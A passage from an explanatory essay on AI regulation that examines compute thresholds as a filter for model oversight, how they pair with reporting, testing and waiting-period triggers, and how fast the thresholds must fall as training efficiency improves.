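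Unlike the research ban, a waiting period would let people and older models keep improving algorithms. That makes it much easier to accept, but a compute limit would still loosen as algorithms improved. Amodei calls a pause in progress "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would then build advanced AI first.

### Adding other triggers to a compute filter

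Regulators could use a compute threshold to choose which models need further checks, so they would not have to test thousands of small ones. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends pairing the threshold with a way to update it. A developer planning a large run would notify the regulator, report the loss during training, and have the model tested before using it widely. Regulators could also require a waiting period before the developer used the model for AI research. Each check would cover something that the compute figure does not measure.

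How a law combines its triggers matters as much as which ones it includes. California's strictest duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds, so an efficient developer can escape them by staying below either one. Europe's rules are wider because the Commission can also designate models below its compute threshold. This could catch a model like DeepSeek-V3, but only if officials notice and test it, and it leaves the company less certain of its duties when it plans a training run.

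A filter also has to start well below the level that worries the regulator, or efficient models will never reach the later checks. A regulator might want to examine every model as capable as those that take 10^25 FLOP to train today, but be able to revise the threshold only every two years. If training efficiency improves 3× a year, the threshold has to start nine times lower, at about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and at 6× a year it has to start 36 times lower, at about 2.8 × 10^23. A training run at the lower of these thresholds costs around $400,000 in rented H100 time, so the filter would cover many more developers than Europe's present threshold for systemic risk.
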